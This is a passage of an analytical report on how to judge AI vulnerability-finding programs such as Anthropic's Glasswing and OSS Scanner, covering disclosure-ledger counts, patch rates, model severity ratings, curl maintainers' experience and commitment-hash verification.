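Anthropic warns that the rate is only one proxy for impact, but it has also extrapolated from a similar rate. In its May update, Anthropic reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical, and had agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them. It applied this percentage to all 6,202 and wrote that the model was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. Applying the percentage only to findings rated high or critical was more careful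 than applying it to all 23,019 candidates. Anthropic still assumed that the 1,752 were typical of the other 4,450, and it did not say how it had chosen the 1,752.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they count unreported candidates as failures to patch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". The ratio is 0.57%, or 1.7% with the dashboard's 629 patches. In both cases, most of the findings are candidates that maintainers can't fix because nobody has reported them. If Anthropic scanned twice as much code tomorrow, the ratio would fall by half even if its reports were just as good and maintainers worked just as diligently.

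The ratio measures how much of the model's output has led to safer software so far. Its low value is a fair criticism of a company that advertises the output, but the criticism is about throughput. VulnCheck presents it next to its doubts about the true positive rate, as though few fixes and low accuracy were the same thing. The relevant figure for judging what happens to the reports themselves is 629 out of 5,087, or 12.4%, which is still low.

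### Why 217, 442 and 629 are all counts of success

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has audited Anthropic's claims since the week after the launch. VulnCheck sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, so it benefits when people believe that raw counts of flaws matter less than knowing which ones are dangerous. Garrity's posts have ended with pitches for its products. But he keeps his list of CVEs in a public repository, where anyone can check it, and his audits have found real gaps.

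The first of them shows how little there was to count in April. VulnCheck searched the whole CVE database for "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools and in other companies' integrations with them. The other 40 credited Anthropic or researchers working with it, but 28 of those were Firefox flaws published in February and March, before Glasswing existed. Only one CVE, for a flaw in FreeBSD, was explicitly attributed to Glasswing, although Anthropic was claiming thousands of serious vulnerabilities at the time.

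When the disclosure ledger appeared in May, it did not include that FreeBSD flaw. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) pointed this out in June, along with a larger discrepancy between the ledger, which marked 27 findings as fixed, and the dashboard, which counted 88 published advisories. The FreeBSD flaw is now on the dashboard, but the discrepancy has grown. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 findings marked fixed in the ledger and 421 patched on the dashboard. By November, the ledger had 217 and the dashboard 629.

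In about two months, fixes rose by 15 on one count and by 208 on the other. VulnCheck's November post used the smaller number and concluded that fixes had nearly stopped. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a check of that post by a small German technology site, treats the 217 as a subset of the 629, and the arithmetic supports this. According to Poireault, the ledger listed 4,866 findings as reported but not marked fixed. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, four short of the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports. The other 412 patched findings are therefore probably in the ledger under "disclosed", a label that means only that Anthropic has sent the report.

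It is less clear why the label hasn't changed. Some delay is expected, because the ledger shows a finding's project and identifier only after its disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a patch. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches when Garrity wrote on September 8, and all of them were at least 55 days old by November 2. With a 45-day wait, the ledger should have listed around 400 fixes by then. Anthropic's policy allows extensions and exceptions, the company updates the ledger in occasional large batches, and its glossary doesn't define "fixed". Any of these could account for the missing 200 or so. Outsiders can't tell which, and this is a fault in Anthropic's record-keeping even if all 629 patches are real.

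The 442 is Garrity's count of the CVEs he can attribute to Anthropic, based on CVE credits, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel, the ledger and his own reading of advisories. It includes the Firefox flaws from before the launch and flaws found by outside researchers who used Claude. It leaves out any flaw that a maintainer fixed without requesting a CVE, as Anthropic says some do. It is therefore neither a subset of the 629 nor a correction of it. VulnCheck compares the 442 with the 217 and notes that it has tracked more than twice as many as Anthropic has disclosed. The 230 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard are a closer comparison, but they are also only about half of Garrity's total.

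Garrity's list is another reason to doubt that fixes have stalled. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the list contained 300 vulnerabilities in late September. On November 9 it contained 442. A CVE doesn't mean that a flaw has been fixed, and some of the additions may be older flaws that Garrity had missed. Still, the list grew by almost half while the number of fixes in the ledger barely changed.

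VulnCheck also misread the ledger's duplicates. Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650 between September and November, and VulnCheck took this as proof that other researchers were finding the same flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. A flaw that somebody else had already found would be marked "withdrawn", a category with 419 entries that also includes paperwork changes. Rediscovery does happen, and Garrity found 18 flaws in the September ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

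VulnCheck understated the duplicate rate. It divided the 1,654 duplicates by all 37,966 candidates and got 4.4%, but Anthropic marks duplicates only in the ledger, which has 7,349 entries, so the rate there is 22.5%. The 37,966 supposedly distinct candidates therefore probably include many repeats too.

Some confusion comes from the vocabulary. VulnCheck wrote that Anthropic had "made public" 7,349 findings, but most of these are commitment hashes with a status beside them, and outsiders can't see which software they concern. The day after the dashboard opened, Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith had warned in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) that by "disclosed" Anthropic meant "reported to maintainers". Poireault's article in Infosecurity Magazine made a more serious mistake by describing the 5,276 ledger entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn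 as validated. Most of them had reached maintainers without any outside review.

VulnCheck's other main argument is that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, one in the publishing software Ghost and one in a file server called Rejetto, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because we would expect few exploited flaws both if the flaws were trivial and if maintainers fixed the serious ones before attackers found them. A comparison with the exploited share of similar CVEs from other sources would help, but VulnCheck's post doesn't include one.

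### How many of the flaws are serious

A vulnerability count gives every flaw the same weight. The dashboard counts a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, which would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. It also counts a low-severity flaw in the same library that lets an attacker write two bytes past the end of a piece of memory. Developers address this by announcing how many findings are "high or critical", which only helps if the ratings are right.

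Claude tends to rate vulnerabilities as more severe than reviewers and maintainers do. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were serious. The gap is wider when maintainers do the rating. Garrity found that, among findings in the September ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

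The November dashboard seems more encouraging. It compares Claude's ratings with the outside firms' for 1,868 findings, and the two agree exactly on 88% of them. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms gave 1,373 (96%) one of those two ratings. In May, the corresponding figure was 69%, excluding false alarms.

Claude may have become better at rating severity, but much of the improvement could come from how the findings were selected. The comparison covers only findings on the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the most serious ones first. A finding that a firm downgraded to medium would therefore have been less likely to reach the ledger. Agreement is also weaker on critical ratings, which Claude gave to 302 of these findings and the firms confirmed for about 170.

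Garrity's comparison has weaknesses too. He didn't say how many findings it covered, and maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue an advisory, so those findings may not be typical. Anthropic attributes such gaps to projects' own severity rules, which aren't available to Claude when it rates a flaw. This is plausible, since a memory error that is critical in a web server may be minor in a tool that only developers run on their own files. Maintainers may also have some reason to play down flaws in their own software. Garrity rightly complains that the ledger leaves out scores under CVSS, the standard system for rating vulnerabilities. Those scores break a rating down into parts, such as whether an attacker needs a password first, and would let outsiders see where Claude and the maintainers disagree.

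A claim about "high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities" means little unless the developer says who rated them. If the model did, maintainers may well rate a large share of them lower.

### Why so few patches

Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and he was right about the numbers. At the time, the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic considered high or critical severity. Schneier also said there was "something fishy about the data" that he didn't understand.

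Anthropic had offered three explanations in the May update he was criticizing. It was early in the 90-day disclosure period, so more patches would come. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic was probably missing some of those fixes, though it was using Claude to look for them. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

If time had been the main problem, five more months should have been enough for most of the May reports to be patched. The dashboard doesn't track those reports separately, but we can calculate an upper limit. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for the 1,596 reports sent by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those reports after more than five months. Removing duplicates from the May total at the rate found in the whole ledger would raise the limit to about half. The true share is surely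 lower, because some of the patches must be for later reports. Many of the May reports therefore either went unfixed for well beyond 90 days or were fixed without Anthropic noticing.

The low overall rate in November partly reflects timing. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported findings in early September and nearly 5,100 two months later, so more than half of the reports were probably less than two months old. A program that sends reports faster and faster will always have a patch rate that looks poor, because there has been no time to patch the newest findings. For the same reason, a developer could improve its rate by no longer sending reports.

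Anthropic's two-week average for patching a flaw needs similar care, because it can include only flaws that already had a patch. In May, those made up one in seven serious reports, and the slow cases were not yet part of the average.

The remaining explanation is that maintainers are overloaded, which Anthropic itself called "a genuine problem." That fits the falling rate of acknowledgments and the contrast with companies that fix their own code. Anthropic wrote in May that customers of its Claude Security product had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a less capable model than Mythos. Those customers had paid staff and didn't need coordinated disclosure. But overload can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers also reject reports. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of the download tool curl had dismissed 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities.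 The dashboard has no row for rejections, so rejected reports show up as unpatched, just like reports that maintainers haven't opened.

KIberblick contrasts this with its own small scanning project, which produced 120 findings in 15 open-source projects. It checked each finding and included proof before sending it, and 80% are now fixed. The site is promoting its own work, and 120 reports are much easier to handle than 5,000, but the project still shows that a low patch rate is not inevitable when a model finds the flaws.

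### The partner total

The largest numbers from Glasswing come from its partners, not from open-source software. In May Anthropic announced that the partners, then about 50 organizations, had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. On October 6 it gave a new total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partners had found between April and July. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) led with that figure, rounding it to more than 100,000.

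None of these flaws has to appear on the dashboard, because they are mostly in the partners' own products and systems. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic's open-source scanning found another 5,500 verified vulnerabilities, so an audit like Garrity's can't check about 96% of the combined total. Outside firms confirmed the open-source findings, but the partner total comes from a survey, and each partner may have defined "verified" or even "vulnerability" differently.

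Because only some of the partners had answered, Anthropic estimated that the true impact was at least five times higher. That would be right if the partners who didn't answer had found as many vulnerabilities as those who did. But a security team that found thousands is probably more eager to answer such a survey than one that found a dozen. Anthropic may have corrected for this, but the quoted part of the announcement doesn't show how.

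The partner total is plausible. Ten thousand serious flaws among 50 large organizations averages 200 each, and Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic, reported 400 in its own critical systems. Many partners can also fix what they find without waiting for a volunteer, so the open-source figures probably understate what the program has achieved. The most useful partner claim in the May update is that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. It specifies the product and version and counts fixes, so an outsider knows where to look. By contrast, the 129,000 is a count of discoveries, and Anthropic didn't say how many of them the partners had fixed. Until it does, the figure, like the partner list, is evidence that a program with little substance could also produce.

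### What OpenAI and Google count

OpenAI and Google attract fewer arguments of this kind because they give critics fewer figures from which to calculate ratios. OpenAI's most prominent figure for Daybreak, 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, and Google's figure of more than 650 participants in Fairwind both measure users rather than fixes.

Google's older projects provide better evidence. Each entry in its public issue list for Big Sleep covers a particular flaw in a named product, so outsiders can examine the entries one by one, which they can't do with most of Anthropic's ledger. But the list includes only flaws that Google reported, so it leaves out earlier false alarms and can't be used to calculate an error rate. Google also counted 72 CodeMender fixes that open-source projects had accepted by October 2025. These are real outcomes, since a maintainer had to approve each one,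 but calculating CodeMender's success rate would also require the number of fixes that projects rejected.

### The minimum a program should report

A short set of figures would settle most of the disputes above:

- How many reports the developer sent each month, without duplicates, and how many of them somebody outside the company had reviewed first.
- What had happened to each month's reports after 90 and 180 days: how many the maintainers had patched, rejected as not vulnerabilities, declined to fix or left unanswered.
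- The share of false alarms in a random sample of all candidates.
- How severe the maintainers considered the flaws, and how many flaws they rated.
- For partners, how many the developer surveyed, how many answered, and how many flaws they fixed as well as found.
- A public identifier or a link to the patch for every fixed flaw once the waiting period is over, and a dated note whenever a definition changes.

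Anthropic already publishes parts of this, including notes on some changed definitions, and its ledger contains many of the dates needed for the monthly figures. The random sample would be new, but checking 400 randomly chosen candidates would be enough to estimate the share of real flaws among all 37,966 to within about five percentage points. The outside firms reviewed almost 4,500 candidates between May and November, so the sample would have been less than a tenth of their work.

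## Asking the people who receive the reports

Anthropic's dashboard has a row for reports that maintainers answered, but none for reports they were glad to get. Daniel Stenberg, a maintainer who writes about that difference in unusual detail, founded curl, a tool and code library for transferring data, almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and printers. Curl's security team received findings from Anthropic's models at least three times in 2026. Someone who heard about only one of those occasions could form a very different opinion of the program depending on which one it was.

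### What happened at curl

Glasswing offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg accepted. He signed a contract, waited for weeks, and eventually let someone who already had access run the scan for him. The report, which arrived on May 6, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, though only the model had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three described behavior that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities, almost none of which were false alarms.

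Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found more or subtler problems than earlier AI tools. Three of those tools, from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more CVEs. But he also noted that the first tools had the easy bugs to find, so a better tool could still find less if it scanned the code after those three. His post is therefore strong evidence that the first Mythos scan did little for curl, but only weak evidence about how Mythos compares with its rivals.

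In late October, another curl maintainer, Max Dymond, enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects and emails them the results without human review. The first email, on November 5, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. VulnCheck's count of 19 rejections out of 34 reports is from November 9, when curl had posted only part of the batch. Of the other 15, curl had confirmed six as low severity and had not yet decided on nine.

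The final count in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* is worse for Anthropic in one way, because only five of the 45 reports (11%) described vulnerabilities, all of low severity. But VulnCheck's count of rejections didn't show that most of the rejected reports described real bugs. Thirty-six did, so 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified something to fix. Three others described things that weren't bugs. The last one had the problem backward, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

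Seven weeks before that email, the same scanner had produced a far more valuable report. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic told curl about a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. If curl was uploading a file to a malicious server, the server could break off the transfer at the right moment, fill the released memory with its own data, and make curl run the attacker's code. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity, and released its next version two weeks early. The team had given only two other flaws that rating since 2021. Stenberg called the report "awesome", though he thought a real attack would be extremely difficult. The victim would have to upload a file of about the right size, and the attacker would have to know how memory was arranged on that system. The most likely result was a crash.

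Across these three occasions, curl received 51 claimed vulnerabilities and confirmed seven, six of them minor. A critic who quotes the 5 out of 45 and a developer who quotes the September flaw are both accurate. For curl's users, the September report probably mattered more than the other 50 combined.

Stenberg is not a neutral judge. He sells support for curl, whose reputation depends on its security, and his team decides which bugs count as vulnerabilities. But the curl project now handles minor reports in public, so anyone can read the 45 issues and dispute the team's decisions.

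### Why Anthropic's own test came out so differently

Before the launch, penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, had assessed findings from an early version of OSS Scanner. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results, which are very different from curl's.

| | Anthropic's pilot | Curl's November batch |
|---|---|---|
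| Findings | 97 in 48 projects | 45 in one project |
| Reported severity | High or critical | 1 medium, 44 low |
| Who judged them | Penetration testers | Curl's maintainers |
| Real problem in the code | 96 (99%) | 41 (91%) |
| Met the judges' standard | 85 (88%) met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 5 (11%) counted as vulnerabilities |

Of the 12 pilot findings that fell short, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

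Differences in severity probably explain much of the gap. The pilot covered only findings rated high or critical, and curl's batch had none of those, so the two results don't contradict each other. A project deciding whether to enroll needs both figures, because the pilot suggests that the scanner's high-severity reports are usually right, while curl's batch shows what a maintainer may receive when the scanner reports nothing that severe.

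The results also depend on which project is scanned. Curl's developers have tested and audited their code for decades, and several AI tools had already searched it. When few serious flaws are left, most of a thorough scanner's findings will be trivial. The pilot's 97 findings came from 48 projects, about two each, and most of those projects have probably had less scrutiny than curl.

The judges also applied different standards. Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model, meaning its assumptions about who might attack, what the attacker controls and what the software is supposed to withstand. Suppose the picture library's maintainer tells programmers, in the documentation, to set a maximum picture size before opening files from strangers. A model skips that step, opens an enormous file and crashes the library. A penetration tester might reasonably call this a vulnerability,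 because some programmers will also skip the step. The maintainer might just as reasonably answer that the library was never guaranteed to be safe without it.

Stenberg sees many reports of this kind, in which a model tries odd sequences of curl's options until something unexpected happens, even if no real application would use that sequence. He compared the scanner's batch, in which 80% of the reports were ordinary bugs, with the reports curl received earlier in 2026, in which about 43% were. The comparison is imperfect because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling such problems vulnerabilities, so some of the scanner's 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Even so, he concluded that the reports were of high quality but that the scanner labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities.

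Other maintainers have had the same trouble with AI reports in general. One quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* said such reports are usually right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, decided to run its own scans. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* argues that if AI-generated reports are going to arrive anyway, the foundation should produce them with the projects, on the projects' terms and with enough context to make them worth reading.

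OSS Scanner also lets maintainers explain which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. If a project writes this guidance and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities rises sharply in the next scan, the scanner was mainly missing context. If the share hardly changes, the model probably has a deeper problem telling bugs from vulnerabilities.

The makers of OpenSSL, an encryption library, were more enthusiastic than Stenberg. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whom Pogorelec quotes, called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but said that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better, including the ones no human had reviewed. He especially liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them at once. Stenberg also says that invented AI reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that his problem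 now is a large number of good ones. Anthropic describes the same improvement and cites a message on a Linux kernel mailing list. This is evidence that AI-assisted reports in general have improved, and any developer could cite it. Arapov praised Anthropic's reports in particular, but without a count we can't tell whether OpenSSL confirmed one report in ten or nine in ten.

### Who does the checking

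Even accurate reports take time to handle. Stenberg had to turn the scanner's files into 45 public issues, partly with a script and partly by hand, and he spread them over several days to spare his colleagues. The team then had to assess each one. He complains that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. For every real vulnerability, someone also has to work out when it entered the code and write a public advisory. Anthropic supplied patches for several bugs, and a few were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes took human work. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when he wrote his account.

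Suppose assessing a report takes two hours, an invented figure. Curl's maintainers would then have spent 90 hours confirming five minor vulnerabilities, or 18 hours for each. If a security firm had checked the batch first and passed on only those five, the maintainers would have spent 10 hours and Anthropic would have paid for the rest of the checking. Curl would also have missed 36 bug fixes, which have some value but perhaps not enough to justify 80 hours of a security team's time.

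OSS Scanner therefore moves work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. A good argument for this is that Anthropic has thousands of confirmed flaws it hasn't yet reported and many more unreviewed candidates, and users stay exposed in the meantime. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page calls the service an optional fast track for projects that would rather have unchecked reports now than checked ones later.

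Projects choose to join the service, so the complaint that Anthropic forces unchecked reports on volunteers mostly doesn't apply. Maintainers can pause the reports or leave. Unchecked findings carry no 90-day deadline, although one may begin if Anthropic later validates a finding and notifies the project. But choosing to join doesn't guarantee a manageable pace. Anthropic promises in its disclosure policy to try to agree on a sustainable pace with the maintainer before sending a project large volumes of findings. Curl had asked for its reports, but all 45 came in a single email, and Stenberg set the pace himself.

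The service is also meant for projects that already keep up with verified high- and critical-severity reports. This is sensible, since an overwhelmed team would gain little from another 45 reports. But it means that OSS Scanner isn't designed for overstretched volunteers, who may maintain some of the most dangerous code, and that praise from enrolled projects will come from teams that had time to spare. The number of projects that stay would be more informative than this praise. Stenberg wrote that curl might reasonably reconsider its participation if the findings remain this trivial. Anthropic could publish how many projects have joined, paused and left.

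By May, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. His wife had begun to worry about his working hours. In July, the team refused all vulnerability reports for a month, which he called possibly its best decision in a long while. The break gave the maintainers time for the features and documentation they had been neglecting. A vulnerability count doesn't measure this kind of displaced work. The volume of reports then led curl, a careful project, to give up part of coordinated disclosure. From October 26, it required people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public instead of privately, which Stenberg acknowledged gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

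Anthropic is responsible for only a small part of this. It sent curl 45 reports in one email, about six weeks' worth at the May rate, but curl has received hundreds of AI-assisted reports from many different people. Metabase (2026), which makes open-source software for analyzing data, also saw a jump in the number and quality of reports and found no single vendor or model behind it. It had suspected Claude Security until it noticed that the increase began before Anthropic announced the product. The overall increase in reports also began before Glasswing, which is a problem for critics who blame Glasswing for all of it.

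Patch the Planet leaves less of the work to maintainers because OpenAI has experts check the findings first. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each selected project, finding bugs and writing reports and patches. One maintainer was grateful that the work began with a conversation about earlier audits and which code had received the least attention. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the first week produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issue reports across 19 projects.

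As of its latest totals, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had accepted 472 patches, or 23% of the issues reported. That is almost double the 12.4% of Anthropic's reports that had a patch in November, but the two figures measure different things. Trail of Bits counts "issues", which may include ordinary bugs, and it writes many of the patches itself. It also works with projects that applied for help, whereas much of Anthropic's scanning covers projects that didn't. Still, the comparison suggests that people who write patches get more flaws fixed than people who only send reports. Two-thirds of the issues had no patch, so even a week of expert help leaves maintainers with many issues to fix themselves.

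Trail of Bits also publishes nine comments from maintainers, all favorable, as one would expect on a page that invites other projects to apply. The specific ones are still useful. Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in a project that had been through a security audit the year before and had received countless AI scans. Even the happiest maintainers mention the workload. One now has "hundreds of actionable bug reports", and another expects to need a while to get through the findings.

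### When somebody else finds the same flaw

A maintainer can also say whether a report contained anything new. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it, so Anthropic's report added almost nothing. The 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic contacted them may be similar, although some of those fixes could have been accidental, for example if a developer rewrote the faulty code for another reason. VulnCheck expects more such cases the longer Anthropic waits to report its findings.

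Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found the same problems if curl hadn't asked for its 45 reports, because so many now have capable models. That is a reason to give Anthropic less credit, but also to take the flaws more seriously, since attackers have capable models too.

Finding a flaw even slightly earlier than other defenders can be valuable if attackers are likely to exploit it soon. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that other defenders would have fixed an easily found flaw within a month, and attackers had a 10% chance of exploiting it during that month. Finding it a month early removes that risk. Now suppose an obscure flaw would have stayed hidden for five years, with a 0.1% chance of an attack each month. Finding it early removes about a 6% risk, so the easily found flaw is the more valuable discovery in this example.

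The overlap between different teams' findings can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams scan the picture library separately. One finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 30% of the flaws the first team found. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the library, there are about 100 in total. The teams found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. A large overlap would suggest that defenders are running out of flaws to find, which would be good for users but would weaken any one developer's claim to be indispensable.

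Nobody has published the lists needed to do this for Glasswing as a whole, and the individual cases differ. Aisle's OpenSSL flaw shows that different tools sometimes find the same bug. But a cryptography project told Trail of Bits that Patch the Planet had found long-lived security bugs that several audits and an extensive AI bug hunt had missed.

A few weeks also matter more when many people use the software. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) reports that a large share of websites went down in October 2026 amid alarm over vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of sites. Finding a serious flaw in such widely used software shortly before anyone else could protect a great many people, provided that they install the fix. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that shared software needs sustained investment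 as well as fixes. Maintainers can say when they released a fix, but usually not how many sites are running it.

### What partners have to gain

Companies in Glasswing report better results than curl did. Anthropic reported in its May update that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems and that Cloudflare's team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos had helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but it didn't name the bank, so outsiders can't ask the bank about it.

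Mozilla's result is stronger evidence because it includes a comparison. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. At curl, Mythos searched code that other tools had already cleaned up, so there were fewer bugs left to find. This was partly true at Mozilla too, where the older model had already been used, and Mythos still found far more. Mozilla may also have searched more code the second time or assigned more people to the work, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase.

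Partners have commercial reasons to praise the program. Anthropic decides which of them keep early access, and some sell security products that customers may find more attractive because of the association. A company that praises the program is also praising its own decision to join. But it is embarrassing to admit to hundreds of serious flaws in your own systems, so Cloudflare's admission of 400 is more believable than a general compliment would be. Still, a company can present a large number of flaws as proof of how hard it is looking, especially after it has fixed them.

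A researcher who wants a fair picture should choose maintainers at random from the public ledger, not from a page of testimonials, and should include projects that declined the service or left it. These are useful questions for a maintainer:

- Did you ask for the reports, and who decided how fast they came?
- How many were vulnerabilities, how many were ordinary bugs and how many were wrong? Can outsiders read your reasons?
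- How many hours did your team spend on them, and what did it put off?
- How often could you use the supplied patch or test without much extra work?
- Had anyone else reported the same flaws, and when?
- What was the worst flaw, and would you sign up again?

A partner needs different questions, because it usually has paid staff and a business relationship with the developer:

- How many of the flaws have you fixed, and in which product versions?
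- What was the false-alarm rate, as a number, and who measured it?
- Which other tools did you run on the same code, in what order and with how much staff time?
- What do you receive from the developer, and does any agreement limit what you can say about the results?
- Would you pay full price to keep using the model?

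## Checking who verified the claims

A maintainer can judge the reports on one project, and a partner can count the flaws in its own products, but neither can tell whether Anthropic's totals are right or whether Mythos does anything that cheaper models can't. Answering those questions requires seeing more of the evidence, and most people who can see it either work with the developer or compete with it.

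The table ranks five kinds of check, starting with the one over which the developer has the most control.

| Who checks | What the developer controls | What the check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms the developer hires | Which findings they see and which results it publishes | Whether those findings are real bugs | The quality of everything they didn't see |
| Anyone who recomputes a commitment hash | What it commits to and when it reveals it | That a document hasn't changed | Whether the document is true |
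| A government institute | Which version of the model the institute gets | How the model performs on the institute's own tasks | Whether the program makes anyone safer |
| Outsiders with other models | Which flaws it chose to showcase | That other models can find the same flaws | How the restricted model would do on the same task |
| Organizers of an open contest | Nothing | What share of planted flaws each entrant finds | How entrants do on flaws that nobody planted |

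A verifier that is independent of the developer can still have a stake in the result. A rival security company has no obligation to Anthropic, but it gains customers if people believe that Mythos is ordinary.

### Reviewers the developer hires

The dashboard's About page lists the six firms that triage Anthropic's findings, and Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* calls them "independent." The firms have reputations to protect, and maintainers would soon complain if one approved invalid findings. Their confirmations are therefore much better evidence than the model's own ratings.

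But Anthropic engaged the firms, and it publishes their results as combined totals. The ledger attributes severity ratings to "Firm" without saying which one, so readers can't tell whether one firm confirms nearly everything while another is strict. In May, the reviewed findings also included a small number that Anthropic had assessed itself. Trail of Bits, which checks findings for OpenAI's Patch the Planet, also has an interest in that project's success, but it publishes its own totals under its own name, so readers know who is responsible for them.

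Anthropic concedes that a firm may sometimes misjudge whether a finding is real, but gives no error rate. It could measure one by mixing findings it knows to be false into those the firms review. Suppose the firms wrongly confirmed 10% of false findings and never rejected a real bug. The share of real bugs among the reviewed findings would then be about 93.6%, instead of the published 94.2%. Even if the firms wrongly confirmed half of the false findings, the share would be about 88%. Honest mistakes would therefore have to be very common to lower the share much.

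The larger problem is what the firms never see, which includes nearly two-thirds of all the reports that maintainers received.

### What a commitment hash proves

The disclosure ledger lets outsiders check one thing without trusting either Anthropic or the firms. Anthropic (2026) describes the procedure, which would work like this for the flaw in the invented picture library:

1. Anthropic writes the details in a fixed format, with the fields in a set order and no spaces between them. They include the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. They also include a separate hash of the test file that demonstrates the flaw. Anything not yet known is recorded as "null".
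2. A public formula called SHA-3-512 turns this document into a code of 128 characters. The same document always produces the same code, but changing a single letter, or even adding a space, produces a completely different one.
3. Anthropic lists the code in the ledger with a date. Readers can't work backward from the code to the flaw. After Anthropic has sent the report, the entry also shows its status and severity ratings.
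4. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and publishes the original document. Anyone can run the document through the formula and compare the result with the code in the ledger.

If the two match, Anthropic hasn't changed the document since committing to it. For example, it couldn't have described a minor crash in June and then, after seeing the maintainer's patch, rewritten the report to claim that an attacker could take over the computer. If a firm later changes its rating, the public page shows the new rating beside the original one.

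A matching hash does not show that the flaw is real, serious or new. The formula works just as well on a false report, the severity rating is only part of the text, and somebody else may have found the flaw earlier. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle, one of the main skeptics about Mythos, published the same kind of hash for a suspected FreeBSD flaw while the project was still investigating its severity. That hash committed Fort to what he had written, but it was not evidence that FreeBSD's security team would agree with him.

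The ledger is also incomplete, with about one entry for every five candidates the models produced. Selective listing can be misleading. A stock tipster could seal ten contradictory predictions in envelopes and open only the one that came true. Anthropic guards against the crudest version of this by never removing a hash, so outsiders can at least count the entries. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the ledger shows only the hash and the date, and outsiders can't learn what the report claimed.

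Anthropic takes the "date committed" in its ledger from its own records, and says this date may be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can be sure only that the document existed by the day somebody else saved a copy of the ledger. If Anthropic and another company both claimed to have found a flaw first, the ledger's date could not settle the dispute. Anthropic could fix this cheaply by registering each hash with an outside timestamping service on the day the hash is made.

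### Government tests of attack ability

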